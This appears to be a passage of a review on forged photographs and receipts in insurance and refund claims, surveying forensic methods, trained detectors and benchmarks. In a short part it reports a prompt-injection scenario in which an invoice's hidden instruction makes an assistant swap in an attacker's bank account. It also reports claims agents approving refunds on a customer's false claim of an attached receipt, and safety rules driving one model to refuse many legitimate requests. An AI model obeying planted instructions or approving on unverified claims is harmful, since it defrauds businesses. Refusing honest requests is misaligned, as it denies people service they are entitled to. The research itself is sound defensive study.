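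A better damage model may therefore lead to more payouts on forged images. A weak model sometimes misses a false dent, just as it misses real ones. Training that helps it find real dents should also help it find false ones that look the same.

Text recognition software also fails to detect forgery. Okamoto, Osada and colleagues (2023), in *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection*, blanked out, added and replaced text in document images, and the software read whatever the altered page showed, even when a person would have noticed the mismatched fonts and backgrounds. They point out that the software "cannot be said to be wrong", since its job is to turn visible text into characters. They argue that more accurate text recognition would not help and that a separate forgery check is necessary.

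### Refund rules and AI agents

Refund software often uses simpler rules. Zhang and colleagues describe platforms that approve a claim automatically if it meets conditions such as a price limit or certain keywords. These platforms assume that the buyer's photographs show the true state of the goods. Under a typical rule, a platform might refund the buyer if the item cost less than 20 yuan, the message contains "mouldy" and the account has had fewer than three refunds this month.

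A dishonest buyer can satisfy every condition. The buyer writes the message, chooses what to order and can spread claims over several accounts, as the man in the Hunan durian case may have done. The price limit caps the loss on each claim, but not the number of claims. Account history is the most useful of the three because it can expose a repeat offender, but it doesn't show whether this fruit is mouldy.

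Some companies now use AI agents, which are language models that can look up orders and issue refunds. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such agents, lists eight duties for a test agent that handles an online retailer's refunds. The agent must identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount, escalate ineligible requests, use only information it has obtained, and reply truthfully. None of these duties requires it to check whether evidence is genuine, so it could perform all eight and still issue a refund for a crack faked in a photo.

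A claim can depend on whether the customer sends a photo at all. In a sample conversation from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer refuses to send pictures of a food order, and the agent withholds a voucher for lack of evidence but offers to discuss one if the customer sends a photo later. A customer who sent a generated picture would do better here than an honest customer who had none.

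The tests that developers use to compare models can fail to measure whether a model detects false images. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 motor, property and health insurance cases built from real claim materials. The best rule accuracy was 95.48%, but the best model applied every relevant rule correctly in only 36.90% of cases, and the best payout accuracy was 73.15%. These scores measure how well a model applies rules to the claim materials. *CyberJurors* (2026) uses 6,000 real e-commerce disputes in which buyers and sellers submitted messages, images and videos. It treats the verdict of 17 human jurors as the correct answer in each case. If a forged photograph deceived the jurors, a model would have to accept it too to score well.

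### Attacks that cause an actual error

Some attacks, such as pixel perturbations (the narrow meaning of "adversarial" described earlier), do make the software misread a picture. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) shows a document model that answers a question about an invoice correctly until a small patch in the top-right corner makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), altered X-rays substantially changed a classifier's results, but a clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for most of them.

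An attacker can also put instructions to the model in a document. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes an invoice with a hidden instruction that causes an assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. This is a scenario, and the paper gives no success rate.

A person who checks the page can catch either attack, and developers can try to fix the model, for example by training it to ignore small patches or by separating document text from instructions. Neither fix would help against an ordinary fake photo of a dent, because the model already describes that picture correctly.

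### False images put to the test

No one appears to have published an experiment that put edited damage photographs through a working claims system and counted the payments, but several tests cover part of the question.

*Effective Damage Data Generation by Fusing Imagery with Human Knowledge* (2025) comes closest to testing whether damage models accept false images. The researchers generated pictures of houses at four levels of damage and ran them through an existing classifier trained on real overhead images of buildings. The classifier graded the generated damage about as well as real damage, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65 on the generated pictures and 0.67 on real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the researchers wanted extra training data and weren't trying to deceive anyone, and grading houses from above differs from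 assessing a car door.

*CT-GAN* (2019) was an earlier and more deliberate test, in medical imaging. It used an older kind of image model to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, a local edit in three dimensions. Three radiologists examined 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had cancer added, and said that 94% of those whose scans had it removed were healthy. A leading screening tool misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

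An obvious remedy is to ask the model whether the picture is real. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested this in *Can You Trust What You See?* on the kinds of pictures people submit in everyday disputes, such as car damage, spoiled food, torn clothing and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 matching fakes. Four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, then judged all 1,400 pictures.

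The models never called a real photograph false, but they missed more than half of the fakes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 58%, and GPT-5.1 caught 32%. On average, the models caught 98% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy, so a confident "real" verdict was not more reliable. A flag from one of these models would deserve attention, but a pass would be weak evidence that an image is real. The test used models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The fakes were all generated from text descriptions, so the results don't cover local edits.

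A test on receipts gave a similar result. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes more than 3,000 forged receipts and forms with altered totals, dates and transaction numbers. GPT-Image-2, which had made the forgeries, classified nearly 85% of them as genuine, and more detailed instructions made it less accurate.

### Agents that decide on a customer's word

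The closest test of refund and claims agents used no images. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, wrote 130 requests that clearly failed the stated criteria because one required item was missing. Some were refund or insurance claims, and others concerned banks and universities. In one, a cabinet had fallen on a food mixer and some plates, and the insurer's verified record showed that it had no proof of ownership. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused the claim. The customer then wrote that a receipt was attached, although nothing was, and the model approved the claim on the grounds that the customer "has now supplied a store receipt".

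The researchers sent such false statements either as the only note on a new request or as a reply to a refusal. They then repeated the replies with an added instruction that everything the customer writes is unverified. Approval rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Statement in a new request | Same statement after a refusal | After a refusal, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.2 | 85.4 | 5.2 |
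| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning on | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.6 | 44.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning on | 3.0 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 36.2 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning on | 46.7 | 95.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

Only a statement that supplied the missing information worked; emotional appeals and polite persistence after a refusal almost never did. The stronger GPT-6.1-Sol approved nothing, so the weakness is not inevitable. However, it was tested only once per case and had helped choose the test cases.

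A company can tell its software to ignore a customer's statements because the software can check the company's own records instead. This is harder to do with photographs. For a broken mug, the photograph may be the only evidence, and software that ignored it could not approve any such claim. Yao and colleagues recommend that a receipt enter the verified record only after a system has confirmed it. If that system only reads the text, a forged receipt enters the record as verified, and even a model that ignores the customer's statements would then approve the claim.

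### What forged pictures add to persuasion

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng et al., 2026) tested agents that manage a person's money and information. An AI attacker posed as a relative, a business or an official and tried to get a payment or private data. Across 608 simulated tasks, the attacker succeeded between 7.1% and 34.5% of the time, depending on which of seven models the agent used. The average success rate rose from 19.9% to 29.2% when the attacker could add forged images, documents, websites and videos. The agents also checked 65.1% of the points they could have verified, up from 54.7%, but the extra checks did not make up for the more convincing story.

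Five added safety rules cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol in the Chinese tasks from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged items that it failed to identify as false rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The model had become more reluctant to act, not better at recognizing forgeries. Reluctant models can also refuse legitimate requests. Claude Opus 5, the hardest model to deceive, refused 32.1% of them, and a similar rate in a claims system would mean refusing many honest customers.

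A model that recognises a forgery may still make the wrong decision. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four small medical models yes/no questions about real scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite, sometimes attaching a fabricated prescription. Across conversations with and without the prescription, the models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. Under one script, the prescription raised the rate of abandoned answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. Under another, it lowered the rate for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps by prompting a closer look at the scan. In 915 conversations a model dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it later abandoned the answer. When a claims system uses one model both to comment on a photograph and to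 decide the claim, the decision may therefore not follow the comment.

### What a proper test would measure

A direct test would submit three kinds of claim to the same system: photographs of intact cars, the same photographs with a false dent added, and photographs of comparable cars with real dents. Suppose the system pays 2% of the claims with untouched photographs of intact cars, 85% of those with false dents and 90% of those with real dents. The 83-point difference between the first two rates measures the effect of the edit. The 5-point difference between the last two measures how well the system tells false damage from real. The test needs the claims with real dents because a system that refused nearly every claim would otherwise look secure.

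The test should cover the whole process, including the fraud score, because another check may stop a claim that the damage model accepts. The results should separate payments from referrals to a person, and local edits from generated images.

Testers should also allow repeated attempts. If a system pays 30% of false claims on the first try and a forger can make three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The sample must also be large enough, because a system that paid none of 200 false claims could still have a true payment rate of up to about 1.5%.

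## Forensic traces of editing in the file and the pixels

Most claims software does not check whether a photograph is genuine, so a business that wants to know needs a separate test. The oldest kind, image forensics, relies on cameras processing every part of a picture in much the same way. Editing one part usually makes it inconsistent with the rest, and each forensic method checks for a different kind of inconsistency.

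Claims photographs have often lost much of this evidence before an examiner sees them. The phone merges several exposures, removes noise and sharpens edges before it saves the file. A messaging app may then shrink the picture and compress it again, the customer may send a screenshot, and the insurer's upload page may resize the image. Honest customers' photographs go through these steps too, so a forensic method helps with claims only if its traces survive the processing and the processing doesn't produce similar traces in genuine pictures.

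### Metadata

A photograph file contains text fields that usually record the phone's make and model and the time the picture was taken, and sometimes the location and the last program that saved the file. Editing programs often write their own name in these fields or remove the ones the camera wrote. An examiner compares the fields with each other and with the claim. A picture dated 3 March cannot show damage from a storm on 9 March unless the phone's clock was wrong.

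Compression settings are another clue. A JPEG file includes a table of the rounding steps that the saving program used, and phones and desktop editors tend to use different tables. If a file lists a certain phone as the camera but has an editor's table, the picture has probably passed through that editor, though the customer may only have cropped it.

Free programs can rewrite all these fields, so consistent metadata is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Missing metadata is weak evidence of fraud, because messaging apps commonly remove it and a screenshot records only the time it was taken, not the time of the original photo. A contradiction is more useful because it gives the insurer a specific reason to ask for the original file. Signed provenance records, which a later section covers, are much harder to rewrite.

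### Repeated JPEG compression

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers, which describe its average brightness and increasingly fine patterns. It then divides each number by a fixed step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. Larger steps make smaller files but lose more detail.

Saving a picture twice leaves a pattern in these numbers. Suppose a phone uses a step of 10 for one of the 64 positions, so the first save leaves only multiples of 10 there. An editor then saves the picture with a step of 7. Dividing by 7 and rounding turns 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70 into 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so 2, 5 and 8 almost never occur. If someone pasted a newly generated dent into the door before the second save, the dent would be compressed only once, and its blocks would contain 2, 5 and 8 about as often as the neighbouring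 values. The examiner looks for a region without the gaps found in the rest of the picture. The examiner can also detect a patch copied from another JPEG if its 8-pixel grid does not line up with the grid around it.

Any app that re-saves a photograph compresses it again, so two compressions alone don't show that it was edited. The evidence is a difference in compression between regions of the image, and it is easy to destroy. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts the block boundaries, and a final save with much larger quantization steps rounds away the gaps that earlier compression left in the coefficient values. Claims photographs often go through both.

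### Why error-level analysis misleads

Error-level analysis is a simpler test based on compression that free websites will run on any picture. The website re-saves the picture as a JPEG at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one, and brightens the difference to make it visible. Users expect a pasted region to change by a different amount from its surroundings and so stand out.

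How much a region changes when the image is re-saved depends mostly on how much detail it contains. On smooth paint, the numbers for fine patterns are all 0 and stay 0 whatever step the program uses, so the door appears black. At the edge of a scratch, one of those numbers might be 40. Re-saving with a step of 7 turns it into 42, an error of 2, so the scratch appears bright whether it is real or fake. A claims handler who tests a genuine photograph of a scratched door would see a bright line where the customer reported the damage, and could easily mistake it for proof of an edit.

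The test also misses forgeries. A false dent with soft shading contains little fine detail, so it appears almost as dark as the paint. If the forger or an upload page re-saves the whole picture, the dent and the door have the same recent saving history. A careful examiner would compare edges only with similar edges elsewhere in the picture, but an otherwise smooth panel may have none. The website produces only a picture to interpret, not a score, so an insurer can't set a threshold or easily measure how often the method wrongly flags honest customers' photos. Insurers should not refuse a claim based on one of these pictures.

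### Copied regions

A forger can make damage look larger by copying a real scratch and pasting it further along the door, or hide an intact part by copying broken pieces over it. To find copies, software slides a small window across the picture, describes the pixels at each position as a list of numbers, and searches for positions with nearly identical lists. One match is weak evidence, because two patches of plain paint look alike. Hundreds of matching pairs separated by the same distance in the same direction suggest that someone copied a whole area.

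Copy-move detection, which looks for duplicated regions within an image, suits claims photographs better than most tests because resizing and recompression affect the original region and its copy in much the same way. Tyagi and Jain (2025) point out in *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* that a forger can defeat simple matching by rotating, flipping or rescaling the copy. Genuine repetition, such as wheel spokes, floor tiles or a box of identical mugs, also causes false alarms.

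Matching copied regions is less useful against image models, because an inpainting model generates a new dent instead of copying an existing one.

### Sensor noise

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a camera's sensor slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbours. This leaves a pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), in every picture the sensor takes. Researchers first calculated PRNU from ordinary photographs in 2005, according to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024).

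An examiner starts with a set of photographs known to come from one phone. A filter smooths each of them, and subtracting the smoothed version leaves a residual *W*, which is mostly noise. If *Iᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in photograph *i* and *Wᵢ* its residual, the estimated fingerprint at that pixel is

*K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²*

The formula gives more weight to bright pictures, where the pattern is stronger. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200, 100 and 150 in three photographs, with residuals of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The numerator is 300 + 20 + 105 = 425 and the denominator is 72,500, so *K̂* is about 0.006. The pixel seems to record 0.6% more light than it should. Examiners use dozens of pictures because random noise hides the pattern in any one of them.

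The examiner then computes the residual *W* of the disputed photograph and compares it with the pattern that the phone would have left:

*ρ = corr(W, I · K̂)*

Here *corr* is the ordinary correlation over all pixels, 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. If another phone took the picture, *ρ* should be close to 0, with a typical spread of about 1/√*N* for *N* pixels. For a million pixels the spread is 0.001, so even a correlation of 0.02 is 20 times the spread and strong evidence of a match.

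Checking a small area is much harder. A 128 × 128 patch around a suspicious dent has only 16,384 pixels, which gives a spread of about 0.008. If the fingerprint were present, the correlation would still be about 0.02, but that is only 2.6 times the spread, so the examiner cannot be confident whether it is there. The method is better at linking a whole picture to a phone than at finding a small edit, and a link to the claimant's phone does not rule out staged damage.

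Resizing and cropping also interfere with fingerprint matching, which requires each pixel to line up with the same spot on the sensor. Examiners can search for the right scale and position, but recompression may already have removed the faint noise they need. The insurer would have to collect reference pictures from the customer's phone, which might be worthwhile for a disputed £10,000 claim but not for a minor one.

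The method assumes that every fingerprint is unique, which may not hold for modern phones. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020) found high rates of false matches among recent devices and attributed them to patterns that the phones' processing may add to many pictures. The researchers could not trace the problem to particular models, software versions or scenes. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) identified one such pattern, diagonal correlations in pictures from several Galaxy S and A phones, which make pictures from different phones appear to match. Raw images, the sensor data before most processing, avoid the false matches, but few customers would have raw files to send.

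However, *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (2026) tested 30 recent phones from three large manufacturers and found that traces of the individual device's fingerprint were still detectable. It proposes judging a match against fingerprints from other phones of the same model running the same software, so that shared patterns cancel out. A forensic laboratory could build such a collection, but a shop deciding refunds could hardly do so.

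### Networks that map altered areas

An examiner can use a neural network trained on edited photographs to mark the pixels that look altered, instead of running each test by hand. TruFor, published in 2023, is one of the best-documented systems. It takes two inputs, the picture and a version of its noise extracted by another network, which has learned the traces that different camera models' processing leaves. Unlike the sensor fingerprint, these traces are common to all phones of a model, so TruFor needs no reference pictures from the customer. It compares regions of one photograph with each other and produces a map of suspicious pixels and an overall score. CAT-Net, another widely used system, looks for regions whose JPEG compression history differs from the rest of the picture.

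Mareen and colleagues tested eight such systems on edits made with Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, a newer family of open models. Their TGIF2 collection has more than 271,000 altered versions of 3,124 photographs. They scored each map with F1, which here measures how well the marked area overlaps the altered area, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Where an editing tool had pasted the new region into the original photograph, CAT-Net scored 0.89 and TruFor 0.75, both good results. Four of the eight systems scored below 0.15.

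On pictures edited with one FLUX.1 model, TruFor's score fell from 0.73 when the altered area followed an object to 0.58 when it was a rectangle in a random place, which suggests that the network relies partly on object outlines. A false dent in the middle of a door has no such outline, so the lower score is probably the better guide for claims. CAT-Net did not have this weakness, but it relies on traces of an image's JPEG history, and a screenshot saved as a PNG contains little of that evidence because the format doesn't use JPEG compression.

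### When the editor redraws the whole picture

The same networks fail almost completely on the other kind of edited picture, where the model regenerates the whole image. CAT-Net's score fell from 0.89 to 0.02 and TruFor's from 0.75 to 0.14.

The reason follows from how each picture is put together. Let *p* be the original photograph, *g* the image model's output, and *m* a mask that is 1 inside the altered area and 0 elsewhere. A tool that pastes produces

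*x = m · g + (1 − m) · p*

so the dent comes from the model and the rest of the door from the camera. The two parts differ in noise and compression history, and the difference is what the networks detect. A tool that redraws everything produces simply *x = g*. The door, the number plate and the dent have all come out of the same model, so their traces match, even though only the dent has changed in any way that matters to the claim. The original noise and the earlier compression are gone from the entire picture.

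Customers are likely to use this second kind of tool, because full regeneration is often the default in chat-based systems (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*). A forger with no technical skill may therefore remove the evidence without knowing it existed.

Redrawing leaves a different clue, because the model may change details it wasn't asked to alter. In one of Mareen and colleagues' examples, it slightly changed a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard. On a car, small lettering or an existing scratch might change in the same way, and an examiner with another photograph of the car could notice.

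Retraining helped only with edits made by tools included in the training data. When Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor on fully redrawn pictures from all the models in the test, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.78. A network trained only on FLUX.1 pictures scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on new FLUX.1 edits, but 0.10 on object edits by Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.20 on those by its successor, SDXL. An insurer doesn't know which editor a claimant used, and new ones appear every few months.

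Mareen and colleagues also ran edited pictures through AI super-resolution, which enlarges a picture by inventing plausible fine detail, and found that it significantly weakened the forensic traces. An honest customer who uses such a tool to make a blurry photograph clearer might therefore erase the evidence that it is genuine. The researchers add that a whole-image detector can flag a real photograph that a generative model has only processed.

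### Whole-image detectors on small edits

When there is no contrast to map, an examiner can use software that judges whether the picture as a whole came from an image model. The next section covers these detectors and their performance on fully generated images. Pandolfini and colleagues tested such detectors on photographs in which a model had changed only part of the scene.

One study tested three detectors trained only on genuine photographs and wholly generated pictures. The strongest was built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. The test images were 337,272 altered and 30,620 genuine pictures from three public collections, including TGIF2. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered picture higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

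The detectors' performance depended heavily on the size of the altered area. All three performed near chance when it covered less than 5% of the picture and improved substantially when it covered more than 20%. At about 65%, the DINOv3 detector did as well as it does on wholly generated pictures. This may be partly because the software shrinks each photograph to a small fixed size before examining it, which also shrinks the edit.

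This makes false car claims harder to detect, especially when the damage is small. In a close-up of a stretch of door 1 metre wide and 75 centimetres high, a dent 15 centimetres across covers about 2% of the image, while a crumpled area of 50 by 40 centimetres covers 27%. In the photo of the whole car, almost any dent would cover less than 5%.

The results also differed by editing model:

| Editing model | Average altered area | AUC of the DINOv3 detector |
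|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint and MAT | 56.4% | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| SDXL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly and three FLUX.1 models | 5.5% | 0.41 to 0.45 |

The models that were hardest to detect also made the smallest edits, so the table alone doesn't show whether newer models or smaller edits made detection harder. But the FLUX.1 pictures included fully redrawn versions, where the size of the edit should matter less because the model made every pixel. If the detectors had recognised those versions, the FLUX.1 scores would have been well above chance, but they were not. Newer models are therefore probably harder to detect, whatever the size of the edit.

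Fully redrawn pictures from older models were much easier to detect. The DINOv3 detector scored 0.95 on average for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.91 for SDXL, even though most of the intended edits were small. In this test, a fairly strong JPEG save lowered its score for redrawn Stable Diffusion 2 pictures only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93, probably because its training had included repeatedly compressed pictures. On this evidence, a whole-image detector can catch some of the cases that a map misses, but neither would reliably catch a small dent added with a recent model.

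### Receipts and invoices

A forger who changes an amount on a receipt alters only a few characters. Document-tampering detectors look for small differences in lettering, character edges, paper texture and JPEG traces. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 published detectors, half of them made for documents, without retraining them, on eight collections of altered documents. One collection contains phone photographs of real receipts whose prices or quantities people had changed with ordinary image editors. The best detector's maps of the edited areas scored an F1 of 0.26 on this collection, though the test had only 35 forged receipts.

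Specialised training did not carry over to another set of altered receipts. A model that scored 0.91 on documents like those it was trained on scored 0.05 on these receipts, while TruFor, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.66.

Part of the problem is the threshold. In these collections, the altered area covered between 0.27% and 4.17% of the image, compared with the 10% to 30% typical of the images used to train general detectors. Many detectors gave the forged characters higher scores than the rest of the page but still below the usual threshold of 0.5, so they flagged nothing. In one case, using ten sample images to choose a new threshold raised the F1 from 0.10 to 0.26. A company that processes expenses could choose its own threshold in the same way, using known forgeries from its files.

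The forgeries in all eight collections were made before generative editing became common. To test newer ones, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used two commercial image models to change one field, usually a number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Each edit took less than a second and cost about a cent. The altered field typically covered 0.9% of the image. On a test set with equal numbers of forged and genuine documents, TruFor reached an AUC of 0.75. A specialist document detector, whose makers had reported 0.98 on older forgeries, reached 0.56, and GPT-4o, asked whether a number had been altered, reached 0.51. The two document studies share an author at Scam.ai, which sells detection and so has an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

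Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to traces that image models don't leave. The edits have no seam from pasted text that was compressed separately and no duplicated patch, and their noise closely resembles that of the surrounding paper. Scanned documents have fewer traces to begin with. According to *Scanned documents forensics* (2025), high-quality scans are usually saved without lossy compression, so tests for JPEG history don't work on them, and bright white paper can trigger false alarms in noise tests.

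Wholly generated documents are also harder to detect than generated photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same image models on 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, then set each of six detectors to pass 95% of genuine pictures. The best detector caught 73% of the generated scenes but only 59% of the generated documents. Areas dense with text were more useful to the detectors than blank paper.

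Documents have one advantage over photographs of dents because their contents have to agree. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), an entry in a document-forgery contest, distinguishes forgeries that leave traces in the pixels from those that look perfect but contain contradictions. Wu and colleagues changed only one field in each document, so the prices on a receipt with a forged total may no longer add up to that total. Text-recognition software already reads those numbers and can add them up even from a blurred, recompressed screenshot, as long as the digits remain legible. A forger can get round the check by changing an item's price, the tax and the total together.

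## Trained detectors and how they fare on new images

A photograph of a dent has no total to check, and if an image model has redrawn the whole picture, there is no seam for a forensic map to show. An insurer can still run a trained detector, which takes the entire picture and returns one score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers build a detector by collecting genuine and generated pictures, labeling them, and adjusting a neural network until its scores match the labels. These detectors often do very well on the collections researchers use to compare them, but far worse on fakes that people have passed off as real or on the output of newer image models.

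### Learning the traces of a generator

The network first converts a picture into a long list of numbers, *z*, called features. It then computes

*p = σ(w · z + b)*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares *p* with the correct answer (1 for a generated picture, 0 for a genuine one), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pictures. The developers then fix the weights and choose a threshold, often 0.5.

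Early detectors learned their features from scratch, mostly from traces people can't see. For example, a generator that enlarges a small picture in stages leaves regular patterns in the finest detail. *FakeVLM-R1* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also lists colours that bleed and textures that are too smooth.

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of detectors trained on generated images. First, some of what they learn is specific to the generators in the training set and carries over poorly to others. Second, they can learn irrelevant differences between genuine and generated images, such as file compression. Genuine images in training sets are often mostly JPEG files and generated ones mostly PNG files, so a detector can separate the two groups by compression alone. In a claims system, such a detector might pass any fake that a messaging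 app had converted to JPEG and flag an honest customer's PNG screenshot.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for marketplace review photographs, which platforms use to approve refunds. In naive tests, its results reflected the files' compression history rather than signs of AI generation. The detector was designed for wholly generated photographs, and its first corrected version classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real.

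### Borrowing features from a larger model

Many newer detectors are built on a large vision model that another team has already trained on an enormous collection of pictures, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The detector's developers leave the large model unchanged, run their labelled pictures through it, and train only *w* and *b*. With so few numbers to adjust, the detector is less able to memorise the quirks of one generator. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors built this way worked better on images from new generators than networks trained from scratch. Developers can also retrain part of the large model, which is called fine-tuning.

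The large models may already have learned what generated pictures look like, because their training collections probably contained many. Xu and colleagues tested this idea without training on labelled fakes. They used models that turn both pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" gives a direction *w*. If *z* is the list of numbers for a photograph, its score is *w · z*, its position along that direction. With a recent model, PE-Core, this method reached an average AUC of 0.957 over 24 test collections. With an older version of CLIP, it reached 0.557, little better than chance.

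The direction also captured features unrelated to forgery. Genuine screenshots, document pages, paintings, illustrations and 3D renders all scored higher than genuine photographs, by 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). A company that used the raw score on expense claims would risk flagging honest screenshots of receipts. The researchers reduced this effect by naming the type of picture in both sentences, so that a word like "painting" cancels out. They also used genuine pictures to measure how much each file format shifts the score, and subtracted that shift.

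The corrected method reached an average AUC of 0.982, against 0.940 for the best of 11 existing detectors in the same comparison. On pictures from the latest generators, it reached 0.963, and none of the existing detectors exceeded 0.900. The method's developers made these measurements themselves, and other detectors with high averages have sometimes done worse on new images. PE-518, a detector discussed below, is one example.

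### Training on copies of real photographs

Another design tries to make the generator's trace the only difference between the two groups of training pictures. Developers can take a generator that works on compressed pictures and run a real photograph through its compressing part, the encoder *E*, and straight back through its expanding part, the decoder *D*:

*x′ = D(E(x))*

If *x* shows a dented blue car, *x′* shows the same car from the same angle, but the generator's decoder has produced every pixel. A detector that learns to separate *x* from *x′* can't rely on the subject, because it is the same in both. Some developers also have the generator add noise to the compressed version and remove it before expanding the image. The training procedure for DDA, a detector from 2025, saves each copy at the JPEG quality of its original, so that the detector can't rely on the file format either.

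The copies are still imperfect substitutes for fakes. Xu and colleagues point out that a copy starts from a real photograph, whereas a generated picture starts from noise, so the two differ in more than the decoder's trace. The detector also learns the marks of the particular generator that made the copies, and another company's decoder may leave different ones.

### Models that give reasons

A claims handler can't tell from a score of 0.93 what is wrong with a picture. Some developers therefore fine-tune multimodal models on pictures paired with a verdict and a written explanation. FakeVLM, an early example, was trained on about 100,000 such pairs, and other AI models wrote most of the explanations.

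Zhu and colleagues, who built FakeVLM, report that it settles on a verdict first and then produces reasons to fit, so it can describe flaws that aren't in the picture. They also report that its training examples focused on flaws in fakes, which led it to treat ordinary noise in genuine photographs as a sign of forgery. For its successor, FakeVLM-R1, they used half as many examples but included many genuine photographs, with notes on why the light, reflections and materials in them were physically plausible. A second stage of training uses rewards to make the model give arguments that an image is real and that it is fake before it answers. If a background is blurred, for instance, the model has to consider whether a wide lens aperture could have caused it.

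Instead of training a detector, a company can ask a general-purpose model such as Gemini or GPT whether a picture is real, as Tan and colleagues did.

### WildAIGC-Bench

Many test collections contain pictures straight from image generators or from communities that share AI art. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected fakes that had circulated publicly, most of them as apparent photographs of real events. Language models regularly searched news sites, fact-checking sites and social posts for candidates. Human reviewers admitted a picture only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as the creator's admission, a visible generator mark or the original photograph. The researchers used no detector to choose pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* contains 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

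They ran 24 systems in three groups. The ten visual detectors output only a score, and they include classifiers on pretrained features and detectors trained on reconstructed photographs. The six forensic specialists are multimodal models fine-tuned for detection, among them FakeVLM. The eight general-purpose models received a picture and a request for a verdict with a short reason. Where a fake appeared inside a social media post, the main results use a crop that shows only the picture. All figures are percentages:

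| | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average of 10 | 27.6 | 11.6 | 58.0 |
| Best of them: B-Free | 36.3 | 3.1 | 66.6 |
| Forensic specialists, average of 6 | 38.7 | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| Best of them: UniGenDet | 45.0 | 9.6 | 67.7 |
| General-purpose models, average of 8 | 51.9 | 5.6 | 73.1 |
| Best of them: Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0 | 1.6 | 79.2 |

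The average visual detector was only eight points better than chance. Even Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of the 24, accepted two in five fakes as genuine. FakeVLM had the highest recall, 66.5%, but it also flagged almost half of the genuine photographs, a fault its developers had described.

The two detectors whose performance fell furthest were versions of a PE-Core model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three collections of web images. The better version, PE-518, had an average balanced accuracy of 95.0% across eight other benchmarks and 60.6% here. It raised few false alarms (1.7%) but caught only 22.8% of the fakes. A lower threshold would not have fixed this, because its AUC also fell, from an average of 0.986 to 0.566, close to chance. All ten visual detectors and all six specialists had lower balanced accuracy here than their average on the eight other benchmarks.

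Different systems often missed the same fakes. Of the 600 fakes, 222 (37%) got past at least three quarters of the 24 systems, and eight got past all of them. Flagging a picture when either a visual detector or a general-purpose model classified it as fake raised recall by a median of 9.4 points over the general-purpose model alone, but the false positive rate also rose by 9.0 points. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of 80 such combinations.

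### Edits and their originals

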